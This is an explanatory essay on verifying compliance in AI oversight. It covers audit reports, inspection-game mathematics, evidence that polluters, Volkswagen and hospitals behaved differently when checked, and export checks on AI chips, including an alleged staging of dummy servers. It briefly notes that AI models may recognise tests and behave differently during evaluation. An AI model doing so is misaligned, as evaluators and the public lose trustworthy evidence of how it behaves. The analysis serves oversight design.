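# One-Off Inspection and Continuing Verification in the Oversight of AI

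## What a check at one moment can show, and for how long

An inspection is a visit, test or review that one party uses to find out whether another is following a rule. Food inspectors visit kitchens, accountants go through a company's books, and nuclear inspectors count fuel assemblies. Governments and companies now use inspections for artificial intelligence too. Officials visit data centres to see whether exported chips are there, specialists test AI models before release, and auditors read developers' safety records. The verifier is whoever carries out the check and reports the result, and the inspected party is the company, state or person whose conduct is checked.

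In a point-in-time inspection, the verifier makes observations at one moment or during one short visit. Persistent verification keeps producing evidence between visits, through means such as resident inspectors, seals, cameras or repeated automatic checks. The difference matters because people go on relying on an inspection result long after the inspector has left.

Suppose an inspector counts 500 chips in a building on 3 March. People may use that count to claim that the owner complied on that day, had been complying all year, or will comply from now on. The claim about 3 March follows almost directly, provided the inspector counted properly and nobody had staged the room for the inspection. The claim about the past year needs further evidence, such as delivery records. No observation supports the claim about the future, which depends on a forecast that nothing important will change.

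A finding can also stop applying when the system or its use changes. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss licensed outside bodies that would judge AI systems against set criteria. They argue that a finding should apply only to a stated version of the system, with stated connections, uses and users. Under that rule, an evaluation of a language model needs review once the developer deploys an update, and nobody may simply assume that the finding holds for another customer base or country.

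### Two types of security report

Accountants issue different types of report for a check at one date and a check over a period. A company that handles other firms' data can hire an accountant to examine its controls, such as access rules, logging and background checks, and issue a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Chris Halterman, who chaired one of the institute's task forces, explained the two types in the Journal of Accountancy's *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011). In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's description matches what exists and whether the controls would meet the criteria if they operated effectively. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether they did operate effectively, and includes the accountant's tests and their results.

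METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2 Type 1)* (2025) is a public example. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its auditor examined the platform it runs those tests on. The auditor judged the design of the controls as of 1 August 2025 and signed the opinion on 16 December, four and a half months later. The opinion holds only if the controls operated effectively on that August day and if Amazon, whose cloud hosts the platform, did its part, which the auditor did not examine. The auditor also cautions against applying the conclusions to the future, since conditions may change and staff may follow procedures less carefully.

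OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, a Type 2 report on a compliance product, contains a far stronger conclusion. Its auditor found that the controls had operated effectively throughout the year from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and signed less than four weeks after the year ended. Yet the auditor attached almost the same caution about the future. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a Type 2 audit as a historical review in which the auditor tests samples from within the period. So even the conclusion about the past year is partly an inference, because the auditor did not watch OneTrust for twelve months but reasoned from dated pieces of evidence to the time between them.

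Halterman noted in 2011 that no generally accepted minimum existed for the length of the audit period, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Should the Scope Period Be for My SOC 2 Type 2* gives three to twelve months as the usual range. A longer period can leave customers relying on older evidence while they wait for the next report. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, where the company posts its compliance documents, lists one Type 2 report for January to June 2025 and the next for July 2025 to June 2026. There is no gap between the two periods, but because OpenAI was moving from six-month to twelve-month audits, a customer who asked for the latest report in June 2026 would have received evidence that stopped almost a year earlier. OpenAI, the company being inspected, gave customers its own assurance that its controls kept operating in the meantime.

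### From the single visit to the signed statement

Verifiers can choose among many arrangements, and it helps to put them in order of how much time they cover.

At one end, the verifier makes a single announced visit. The verifier sees the site only on a day the inspected party knew about in advance, and may miss whatever that party changed for the day. Staging means arranging the inspected thing so that it looks compliant during the check.

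Periodic visits limit how long a lasting violation can go unseen. With yearly visits, a violation that begins the day after the inspector leaves can go unseen for up to twelve months, and one that ends before the next visit may never be found. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois law of July 2026 that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028, and a federal bill that would require assessments every six months. For systems that a developer uses only internally, even intervals shorter than these may be too long. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company can retrain such a system and connect it to new tools at any time, with no public release to mark the change. They fear that the quarterly summaries that California and New York require may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

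An event-triggered visit follows an accident, a new version or a suspicious reading rather than a fixed schedule. Such visits miss any event that nobody recognises or reports.

The inspected party doesn't know the date of an unannounced visit, so it has much less time to stage what inspectors will see, but the visit still samples only a few moments. A resident inspector sees ordinary days as well. Kwon and Casper cite American nuclear plants, where the regulator's inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Resident inspectors still miss what happens in rooms, computer systems and meetings they cannot access, and at sites where no inspector is stationed.

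Seals and sensors keep a record when no inspector is present. An inspector can infer from an intact seal that nobody has opened the container since it was sealed, but not what was inside at the time. A camera records what happens in its field of view. Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record that an item has not been moved or altered.

Attestation allows the most frequent checks. A device or program produces a signed statement of what it is or what it is running, and a verifier can request one remotely every minute. Attestation covers only the devices that take part and what its designers chose to measure, and an approved program can still be used for a forbidden purpose.

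Longer monitoring does not always produce better evidence. A two-day visit by a skilled inspector with unrestricted access can reveal more than a year of readings from a sensor that measures one thing.

### Four places where AI oversight relies on checks

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips. In end-use checks, US officials or the exporters themselves visit the buyer or data centre operator to confirm that the goods are where, and with whom, the exporter declared them to be. US prosecutors have alleged that in one case dummy servers stood in for the real ones.

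In pre-deployment evaluation, a company's own staff, outside specialists or a government institute test what a new model can do and how it behaves before the company releases it. The developer is the inspected party but, unlike anything in a warehouse, the model may detect that it is probably being tested and behave differently.

Audits of AI developers focus on the company more than on any one model. Outside auditors examine whether the company follows its own safety and security rules and the law. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 report, sets out AI Assurance Levels for grading such audits. Kalkar and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's.

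The remaining setting is an international agreement on AI, which so far exists mostly in proposals. Other states or a joint inspectorate would check whether a government and the companies on its territory kept to agreed limits, such as those on training very large models.

### What checking costs

KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains that a Type 2 report costs more than a Type 1 report because the examination covers a longer period and has a broader scope.

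Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. Australia's financial regulator, APRA (2026), studied a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds and found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, so their checks often lagged behind deployment. Waiting for an inspection can also delay a product. Developers who want to avoid that delay can give inspectors too little time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of very short deadlines for outside evaluators.

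Each additional verifier also increases the risk that secrets will leak, because evaluators need data, logs and access to models, and afterwards they hold information that others want. METR counts even the existence of an unreleased model among the sensitive data it must protect.

The more often a check runs, the more false alarms it raises. An automatic check that wrongly signals a violation once in a thousand runs will, if run hourly, raise about nine false alarms a year on a single device and nearly 88,000 on ten thousand devices. Someone has to investigate these alarms or decide to ignore them, and a verifier who gets used to ignoring alarms loses most of the benefit of continuous checking.

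The last drawback is that the inspector can lose independence. A verifier who works inside a company for years, on its terms and perhaps paid by it, sees a great deal but has much to lose by displeasing it. Kalkar and colleagues worry that embedded evaluators will make it normal for developers to decide what outsiders may assess and publish.

### Why continuous checking still needs a dated baseline

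APRA also criticised the firms it studied for relying on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it considers ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Shea Brown (2026), chief executive of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, accepts this criticism in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* but disagrees that continuous monitoring should replace the audit. Brown grants that a reader may learn nothing useful from a March audit about the system in production in September. A rough calculation supports this. If changes large enough to invalidate the audit occur at random, once every two months on average, the chance that none occurs in six months is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent.

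Brown's main example is TS 104 008, a technical standard from the European standards body ETSI that is designed to move away from one-off audits. The standard, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), sets out a procedure for one AI system at a time. The organisation first collects the requirements that apply, from laws, standards and its own policies. It then makes each requirement measurable by setting a threshold, a measuring method and a frequency, and records these in a machine-readable specification. Software gathers the measurements, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. It repeats this on a schedule or when triggered by an event such as a shift in the data or a security anomaly. The most ambitious version ETSI envisages is a "living certificate" that the certifying body's computers renew or revoke as the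 evidence comes in.

Before continuous monitoring can start, however, stakeholders have to review and approve the specification, and they do so again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements. Brown calls this approval a point-in-time gate too, and thinks it is unavoidable. The monitoring software cannot establish that its own metrics capture what the law requires, or that its thresholds are sensible. A second monitor checking the first would have the same limitation, so a competent person eventually has to examine the monitoring setup on a particular day and vouch for it. Continuous assurance therefore moves the point-in-time examination from the AI system, which changes all the time, to the monitoring setup, which changes less often.

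The argument for a baseline is sound. An inspector looks into the container before sealing it for the same reason. The argument is weaker on who must establish the baseline. Brown's firm sells independent examinations of this kind, and Brown reads the standard as making an outside auditor responsible for the baseline. But ETSI also allows self-assessment, in which the company acts as its own auditor. Even an outside auditor may either "verify or formally accept" the set-up that the company has drawn up, and accepting involves much less than verifying. There are good reasons to want an independent baseline, but the standard does not require one.

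It also doesn't settle when a baseline expires. Somebody has to decide whether a change was significant (the more common legal term is "material"), meaning large enough that the earlier result no longer applies. Kwon and Casper found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the California and New York laws all leave much of that decision to the company. They imagine a system assessed in January that its developer adjusts and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be able to do substantially more, although no single step counted as material under the company's own criteria. Fixed thresholds like ETSI's would catch some of this gradual change, because they hold each new measurement to the same limit as in January, but only in the qualities that somebody chose to measure.

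## When an expected check can be gamed, and what surprise adds

Even a finding that has had no time to go out of date can mislead, if the inspected party staged what the inspector saw. Critics who dismiss announced inspections as theatre have this in mind, and their argument needs five premises:

1. The inspected party knows when the check will take place and what the inspector will examine.
2. It can change that thing for as long as the check lasts.
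3. Changing it for the check costs less than complying all the time.
4. The violation leaves no trace for the inspector to find.
5. People rely on the result after the inspector has left.

If all five hold, a violator who plans ahead will pass. But each fails in some common situations, and then a check may work even with months of notice.

Advance notice can be partial. A restaurant owner who has just had the yearly visit can relax for a while without knowing the date of the next one. A violator who can recognise a check as it begins doesn't need to know the date at all. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that ticket inspectors on public transport recovered only about half their cost in fines. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often spotted the inspectors before they could start work.

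An inspection announced in advance can still catch violations that take longer to hide than the notice allows. An operator can stop a forbidden process in minutes, for example, but needs weeks to remove a building. Treaties that allow inspections at short notice rely on this, and so does Australia's accreditation scheme for hospitals, which has required short-notice assessments since July 2023. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) gives 48 hours as an example of such notice and lists tactics that hospitals may use in accreditation assessments, such as putting the most compliant staff on duty. A hospital can probably still rearrange its rota in 48 hours, but it can't retrain its nurses in that time.

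Sometimes preparing for a check is the same as complying. The only way to prepare for an exam on a whole course is to learn the course, whereas a student can cram for a vocabulary quiz overnight and soon forget the words. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, use this difference to explain why teachers give surprise quizzes but schedule major exams in advance.

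If a violation leaves a lasting trace, an inspector can still find it later. Avenhaus analyses a facility that gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which is certain to reveal any violation committed that year. The operator can't game this inspection by behaving well just beforehand. But it may detect a violation months late, and lighter visits during the year serve only to shorten that delay. If the penalty for being caught outweighs the gain from a full year of undetected violation, the lighter visits are unnecessary. Real traces are less dependable than this analysis assumes, because records go missing and smoke disperses.

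The harm from a staged inspection also depends on how much people rely on the result. A pilot's walk around the aircraft before take-off supports one flight, and the next pilot repeats it. Strangers may rely on a certificate for months. If the inspection behind it was staged, the certificate can be worse than none, because without it they might have asked questions.

### Cleaner air on one day in six

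The best measurement of how inspections are gamed when their dates are known in advance comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in outdoor air and judges counties by readings from local monitoring sites. Many sites take a sample only every sixth day, because a monitor costs about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 if it runs daily. The EPA publishes the coming year's sampling dates on its website.

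In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) studied the other five days using a NASA satellite that measures how much sunlight particles in the air block. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends.

That average is small, but the gap varied widely. It was over 7 per cent when a county's readings in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and Zou found no gap when they had been far below it. Other explanations don't fit well, because pollution showed no six-day cycle around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that eventually closed, the gap was about 2.1 per cent while they operated and disappeared afterwards,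 because the air got dirtier on what had been the monitored days. So polluters seem to have cut emissions for a day rather than shifting them to the day after.

Factories probably could not have coordinated this by themselves. Local governments had the forecasts and a motive, because they face penalties when a county fails. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings in which these governments asked residents to drive less or save energy, and found that a warning was about 10 per cent more likely to begin on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the warnings, so it is evidence that some governments took part, but it does not explain the whole gap.

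None of this required tampering with a monitor. The air really was cleaner on those days and the readings were accurate, but it was a mistake to treat those readings as typical of other days.

More frequent sampling narrowed the gap. At sites that sampled every third day, it was below 0.3 per cent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou detected a response at those far from any daily monitor. A plausible reason is that gaming the schedule saves less money when a county has to suppress pollution on 122 days a year rather than 61, because it is then much closer to complying all year.

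Frequent checks don't help if the inspected party can switch the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou compared gaps in monitors' records with the pollution alerts that local governments issue based on their own forecasts. One monitor in Jersey City took a third fewer samples on alert days. They examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas.

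### A test the car could recognise

Volkswagen gamed an emissions test without needing to know its date. In September 2015 the EPA announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official laboratory test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. The agency said the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the permitted level on the road. Zou points out the resemblance to the air-monitoring data, where emissions also dropped below their normal level during the check.

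Surprise tests would have changed nothing as long as the laboratory procedure stayed the same. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software had no test to detect. Once the software existed, it could stage every test in every car with no further effort. AI models that recognise a test pose a related problem for evaluators.

### What hospitals do when inspectors walk in

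People can change what they do once an inspector arrives, even when neither the date nor the test reveals the check in advance. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has made its visits unannounced since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined whether patients fared differently during those visits. It used 2008 to 2012 records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, to compare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

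Of the patients admitted during a visit, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 830 admissions. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.22 points. But when the researchers randomly shuffled the visit dates a thousand times, the real drop was larger than 99.5 per cent of the resulting changes. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41 to 5.93 per cent. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that large teaching hospitals could prevent 3,600 deaths if they kept up this vigilance all year.

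Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School news article, the effect did not seem to come from the things inspectors look at, such as hospital-acquired infections. The researchers suggested that doctors and nurses were simply more alert when observed.

Fewer patients died, so it would be odd to call this staging. Still, an accreditor who took that week as typical would have overrated the hospital. The hospital couldn't prepare for a surprise inspection, but it could react once the inspectors arrived. Surprise therefore works best against violations that take longer to hide than the inspector takes to reach the ward.

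Surprise may also add little where the problems are chronic. Scanlan and colleagues describe a Danish trial in which unannounced hospital surveys were no more effective than announced ones at detecting quality problems. Perhaps a few weeks' warning is too short for a hospital to fix poor record-keeping or a shortage of trained staff, so either kind of visit would reveal them.

### How much checking is enough to deter

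So far the question has been whether an inspector sees the truth. An inspection can also deter violations, but only if the inspected party expects that violating won't be worthwhile.

Suppose a violation would bring it a gain g, while getting caught would leave it worse off by L than if it had complied. An inspection takes place with probability p, and finds the violation with probability d. The violator then loses L with probability p·d and otherwise enjoys g, so on average the violation is worth

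(1 − p·d)·g − p·d·L.

Compliance is worth zero on this scale. It pays at least as well as violation if

p·d ≥ g/(g + L).

Avenhaus derives the same condition for a state that has signed a treaty. If a violation would bring a company $10 million and getting caught would cost it $90 million, a 10 per cent chance of getting caught is enough to deter it. If getting caught would cost only $2.5 million, the chance has to be 80 per cent, which few inspectorates could achieve.

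Much of the benefit of surprise comes from a higher p·d. An announced yearly visit has p = 1, but if staging leaves the inspector only a 5 per cent chance of noticing anything, the product is 0.05. If the inspector instead comes unannounced in one year out of four and has an 80 per cent chance of finding the violation, the product is 0.2, with a quarter of the visits. Given the $10 million gain and the $90 million loss, only the unannounced visits deter the violation.

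Munich's ticket inspections are a simple application. A passenger who doesn't pay saves the fare but pays the fine if caught. The formula then reduces to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough. Avenhaus found that Munich's figures came close to satisfying this rule, and blamed the treasurer's shortfall partly on inspections that weren't really random.

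False alarms raise the threshold, because a party that may be blamed anyway gains less from honesty. In Avenhaus's version, the numerator g grows by the harm from a false accusation multiplied by its probability. The loss L includes only penalties that somebody is willing to impose. If a regulator would never close a company down, the threat of closure adds nothing to L, and the company probably knows that. Outsiders can seldom measure g or L, so the condition is more useful for comparing inspection plans than for calculating the right number of visits.

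### Sampling things and sampling days

An inspector rarely has time to look at everything. Suppose a warehouse should hold 1,000 genuine items, but 50 have been replaced with fakes. The inspector picks 45 items at random. The first is genuine with probability 950/1,000, the second (if the first was genuine) with probability 949/999, and so on. Multiplying the 45 fractions gives a probability of about 0.09 that all 45 are genuine, so the inspector has about a 91 per cent chance of picking at least one fake.

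The size of the warehouse hardly affects the chance of detection if the same share of items is missing. A sample of 45 from 10,000 items, with 500 missing, gives about 90 per cent. With only 5 missing from the original 1,000, the chance drops to 21 per cent. All these figures assume that the inspector recognises every fake in the sample. If the inspector recognises only one fake in five, the 91 per cent falls to about 36 per cent. If the owner knows in advance which 45 items the inspector will examine, it falls to zero, because the owner can make sure that those are genuine.

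An inspector can sample days in the same way. Suppose a violation lasts 30 days, leaves no trace and is obvious to anyone who visits during it. An inspector who visits on 12 days drawn at random from the year has a 65 per cent chance of catching it. If the inspector instead comes on the first of every month, the violator can start on 2 March and finish on 31 March, and the chance is close to zero.

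But the predictable inspector does better against a violation that lasts 60 days and can't be interrupted. Such a violation has to include the first of some month, so the predictable inspector is certain to catch it. The random inspector catches it with a probability of about 89 per cent, because random dates sometimes leave a gap long enough to hide it.

An obvious compromise is to inspect on one random day each month. Against a violator who can't see the inspector come and go, this catches the 30-day violation at least 73 per cent of the time. But suppose the violator is watching, and the March visit falls on 2 March. The inspector won't return before April, so a violation from 3 March to 1 April can be caught only on its last day, and the chance of detection is about 3 per cent.

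### Playing against someone who counts the visits

Mathematicians have studied this kind of problem since the early 1960s, when arms control negotiators needed to know how many inspections a treaty would require. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND Corporation memorandum, is about an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher allowed for the inspected party tampering with the population to escape detection, whereas ordinary sampling theory treats the population as given.

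Later authors call such models inspection games. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, survey their uses in arms control, accounting and environmental surveillance, and treat them as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. Unlike in an ordinary test, where the data come from nature, an opponent with a stake in the outcome may have arranged the data.

von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, describes the version in which visits run out. The inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the inspected party can count them. Take one visit in two months, and suppose that catching a violation is worth as much to the inspector as missing one would cost. An inspector who always goes in the first month leaves the second one free. An even split is also a mistake, because an early visit gives away that no other will follow. The best plan is to go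 in the first month with probability one third, and otherwise to wait. The violator can then do no better by striking early, at a one-third risk of getting caught, than by waiting for a one-third chance that the only visit is already over.

The same reasoning applies to longer schedules. With three visits in twelve months, the inspector should go in the first month with a probability of about 22 per cent, slightly less than the 25 per cent that an even spread would give, because keeping a visit in reserve has value. Von Stengel also shows that the best schedule doesn't depend on whether earlier violations succeeded, which an absent inspector wouldn't normally know.

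The inspector can do better still by committing to the random schedule and announcing the odds, an approach known as inspector leadership. In von Stengel's game, the inspected party then behaves legally as long as any visits remain. This resolves an apparent contradiction in advice about secrecy, since it helps to publish the probability of a visit but keep the date secret. Once the last visit is over, nothing deters the violator for the rest of the period, so an inspectorate that uses up its yearly quota early should keep that secret too.

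Avenhaus reports that arms control officials often object to the whole approach because it assumes that a state that has ratified a treaty might break it. The reply is that to show compliance is a state's best choice, one has to work out what the state would get from a violation. That seems logically right to me, though it doesn't settle how likely violations are.

### When it pays to announce the check

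Surprise checks spread the risk of getting caught over every day and every place, and under the deterrence condition a risk spread that thinly may deter nobody. Lazear (2006) makes this point in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* by comparing school exams with speed traps. He argues that announcing the exact requirements is better for pupils who find learning hard, because incentives have to be concentrated to affect them. This is his response to teachers' worry that pupils who know what the test covers will learn nothing else.

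Suppose ten police cars patrol a hundred miles of road, each watching one mile, and drivers slow down only where they expect at least a 20 per cent chance of getting caught. If the cars hide at random along the whole road, the chance is 10 per cent everywhere and everyone speeds. If the police announce which ten miles they are watching, drivers slow down on those ten. If they announce a fifty-mile stretch and hide the cars at random within it, the chance there is 20 per cent and drivers slow down on all fifty. If the threshold were 5 per cent instead, hiding the cars along the whole road would make drivers slow down on all hundred miles.

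The fifty-mile plan resembles a police crackdown. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that intermittent, intense surveillance at random times or places can be part of the best strategy for police with limited resources. They found support for the theory in Belgian police data on speeding. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* contains a related result for treaty inspectors with two states to watch. The inspectors should concentrate on one state, chosen at random, if doubling the effort more than doubles the chance of finding a violation, and divide their effort between the two if extra effort brings diminishing returns.

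Announced checks can also be better for gathering information. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a company's quality drifts between high and low, and effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't observe quality directly, so the company's income depends on its reputation, which each inspection updates. A regulator who mainly wants to keep the company working hard should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit tomorrow however long ago the last one was. If the dates were fixed, the company could work hard just before each visit and slack off just after, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". But a regulator who mainly wants information should inspect at regular intervals, because a random visit might come soon after the last one, when there is little new to learn. Their example is aircraft maintenance, where American rules require certain checks every 400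 to 600 flight hours.

A regulator who wants the benefits of both scheduled and surprise inspections should combine them. After inspecting a company, the regulator leaves it alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some companies at once and puts the others in a pool, from which it picks companies to inspect at random. The gap between inspections is tolerable because quality lasts, so a company that neglects its equipment during the gap may still have bad equipment when the inspector returns.

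The case for fixed dates is stronger in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), which models companies that can report their own lapses. In this model, the regulator achieves the highest possible compliance with predictable inspections, which it suspends while a company is reporting that it does not comply.

These arguments for fixed dates rest on the assumption that an inspection reveals the true state of affairs at that moment. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a company can prepare for a visit only by actually improving, as the hospitals did. Where a company can fake compliance, an inspection on a fixed date reveals much less, and the regulator has to keep something other than the date secret. For instance, it can announce the day but draw the 45 items only after arriving. The warehouse owner then knows when the inspector will come, but still faces a 91 per cent chance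 of getting caught unless they can find 50 genuine items by that day.

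## Checking where exported AI chips are

In March 2026, US prosecutors accused three men of setting out thousands of imitation servers for inspectors in Southeast Asia after sending the real ones to China. The case shows how someone might deceive inspectors of AI hardware, and why some members of Congress want chips whose location can be verified.

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the export licences and investigates violations. The restrictions don't cover every good chip. Legis1 reported from a July 2026 congressional hearing that Nvidia's H200 chips had begun shipping to China. Nvidia's best chips have remained off limits, which creates an incentive to smuggle them.

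A chip usually changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, about how smugglers exploit this. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other firms manufacture them outside the United States, where American police can't easily intervene. A chip may pass from the designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor, a reseller and finally the company that will use it, and any of these buyers can divert it.

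Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), described a common smuggling pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country legally imports the chips, relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company then disappears. The original export appears lawful, so an inspector at the American border would find nothing wrong, and someone has to check again after the chips have arrived. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used trade data and Chinese government records to trace other routes, including purchases by universities.

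### What an end-use check involves

BIS makes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, officials check before shipment whether the buyer is genuine. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the buyer to see whether the goods are there and being used properly. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes how post-shipment verification works. Specialists use shipping records, licences and intelligence reports to pick risky shipments. They notify an export control officer, who visits the buyer. The specialist then recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means full compliance, and "unfavorable" means signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone elsewhere. "Unverified" means that the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or had vanished.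 If the rating is unfavorable or unverified, the specialist should put the buyer on a watch list.

Few people do this work. Axios (2025) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. A bill summary on Congress.wiki puts the number at 11 for the same year, as did Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove at a hearing covered by the Lokmat Times. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, including 1,786 post-shipment verifications. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent of the checks. If there were 11 or 12 officers all year, each did roughly 140 checks on average, or nearly three a week.

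For China and Hong Kong, the inspector general counted 642 post-shipment verifications selected over five years, against 9.3 million exports, or about one in 14,600. Those exports include goods of every kind, so the share checked may be much higher for AI chips. But the random sampling described earlier needs far larger samples than this to catch anything, so BIS depends on choosing the right shipments to check.

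Even then, a check is useful only if somebody carries it out and acts on the result. Of the 642 verifications, 99 were still open in BIS's case system months or years later. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not processed the results on time, and in 13 cases they had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on the watch list. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations and has since dealt with those 13 cases.

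Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in July that enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Legis1 reported that the administration had asked for $450 million for the bureau and planned to hire more than 300 enforcement officers. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubts that even this would be enough. She suggests that exporters do some of the checking, or that BIS accredit independent auditors, which it doesn't do now.

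Advance notice is a separate difficulty. IBS Electronics, an electronics vendor, describes a letter in which US lawmakers complained that end-use visits in China require advance notice and coordination with the Chinese authorities. Any visit on foreign soil may be hard to carry out without the host government's consent, and the more offices have to approve a visit, the less likely it is to be a surprise.

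### The Super Micro case

The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment. Its claims are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent. Prosecutors don't name the server manufacturer, but BIS identifies it as Super Micro. The defendants are Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker.

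Prosecutors allege that the men directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. They say a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The announcement gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

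The manufacturer had a compliance team whose job was to prevent this. To deceive the team, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing its servers, including at a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. Some of the replicas were later used in a Commerce Department inspection. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared these replicas and their labels in advance, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing so.

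If the allegations are true, most of the premises of the gaming argument held. The conspirators knew that inspectors were coming and roughly what they would look at. They could keep up the deception throughout the visit because the replicas only had to be present. Thousands of empty machines presumably cost very little compared with $2.5 billion of real ones. The manufacturer also had reason to rely on the audit, since a reassuring result would have made it easier to keep supplying Company-1.

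The premise that a violation leaves no trace was less accurate. An inspector in the warehouse may have seen nothing wrong, but the cameras had recorded the preparations, and prosecutors also describe messages about quantities and destinations in China. An investigator with months to collect such evidence can use it, but an officer on a short visit is unlikely to see any of it.

A surprise visit would have left less time to prepare the labels, but the replicas would already have been in the warehouse. In the deterrence condition, replicas reduce d, the chance that a visit finds the violation, and more frequent or less predictable visits raise only p. A better examination would raise d. For example, a non-working server can't pass a test that requires it to run.

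The case is weaker evidence that staging succeeds. Prosecutors wrote that the replicas were an attempt to pass the Commerce inspection, but did not say in their announcement whether the attempt worked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that BIS put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the charges became public, so BIS evidently had suspicions.

Police arrested Liaw and Sun in March, while Chang remained a fugitive. Each faces three conspiracy charges, the most serious carrying up to 20 years in prison. In July, Kessler still described the case to Congress as an indictment.

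### How much smuggling goes undetected

In 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Indictments and press investigations since then make that hard to believe, but the scale of the diversion is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total AI computing capacity. The estimate's 90 per cent interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

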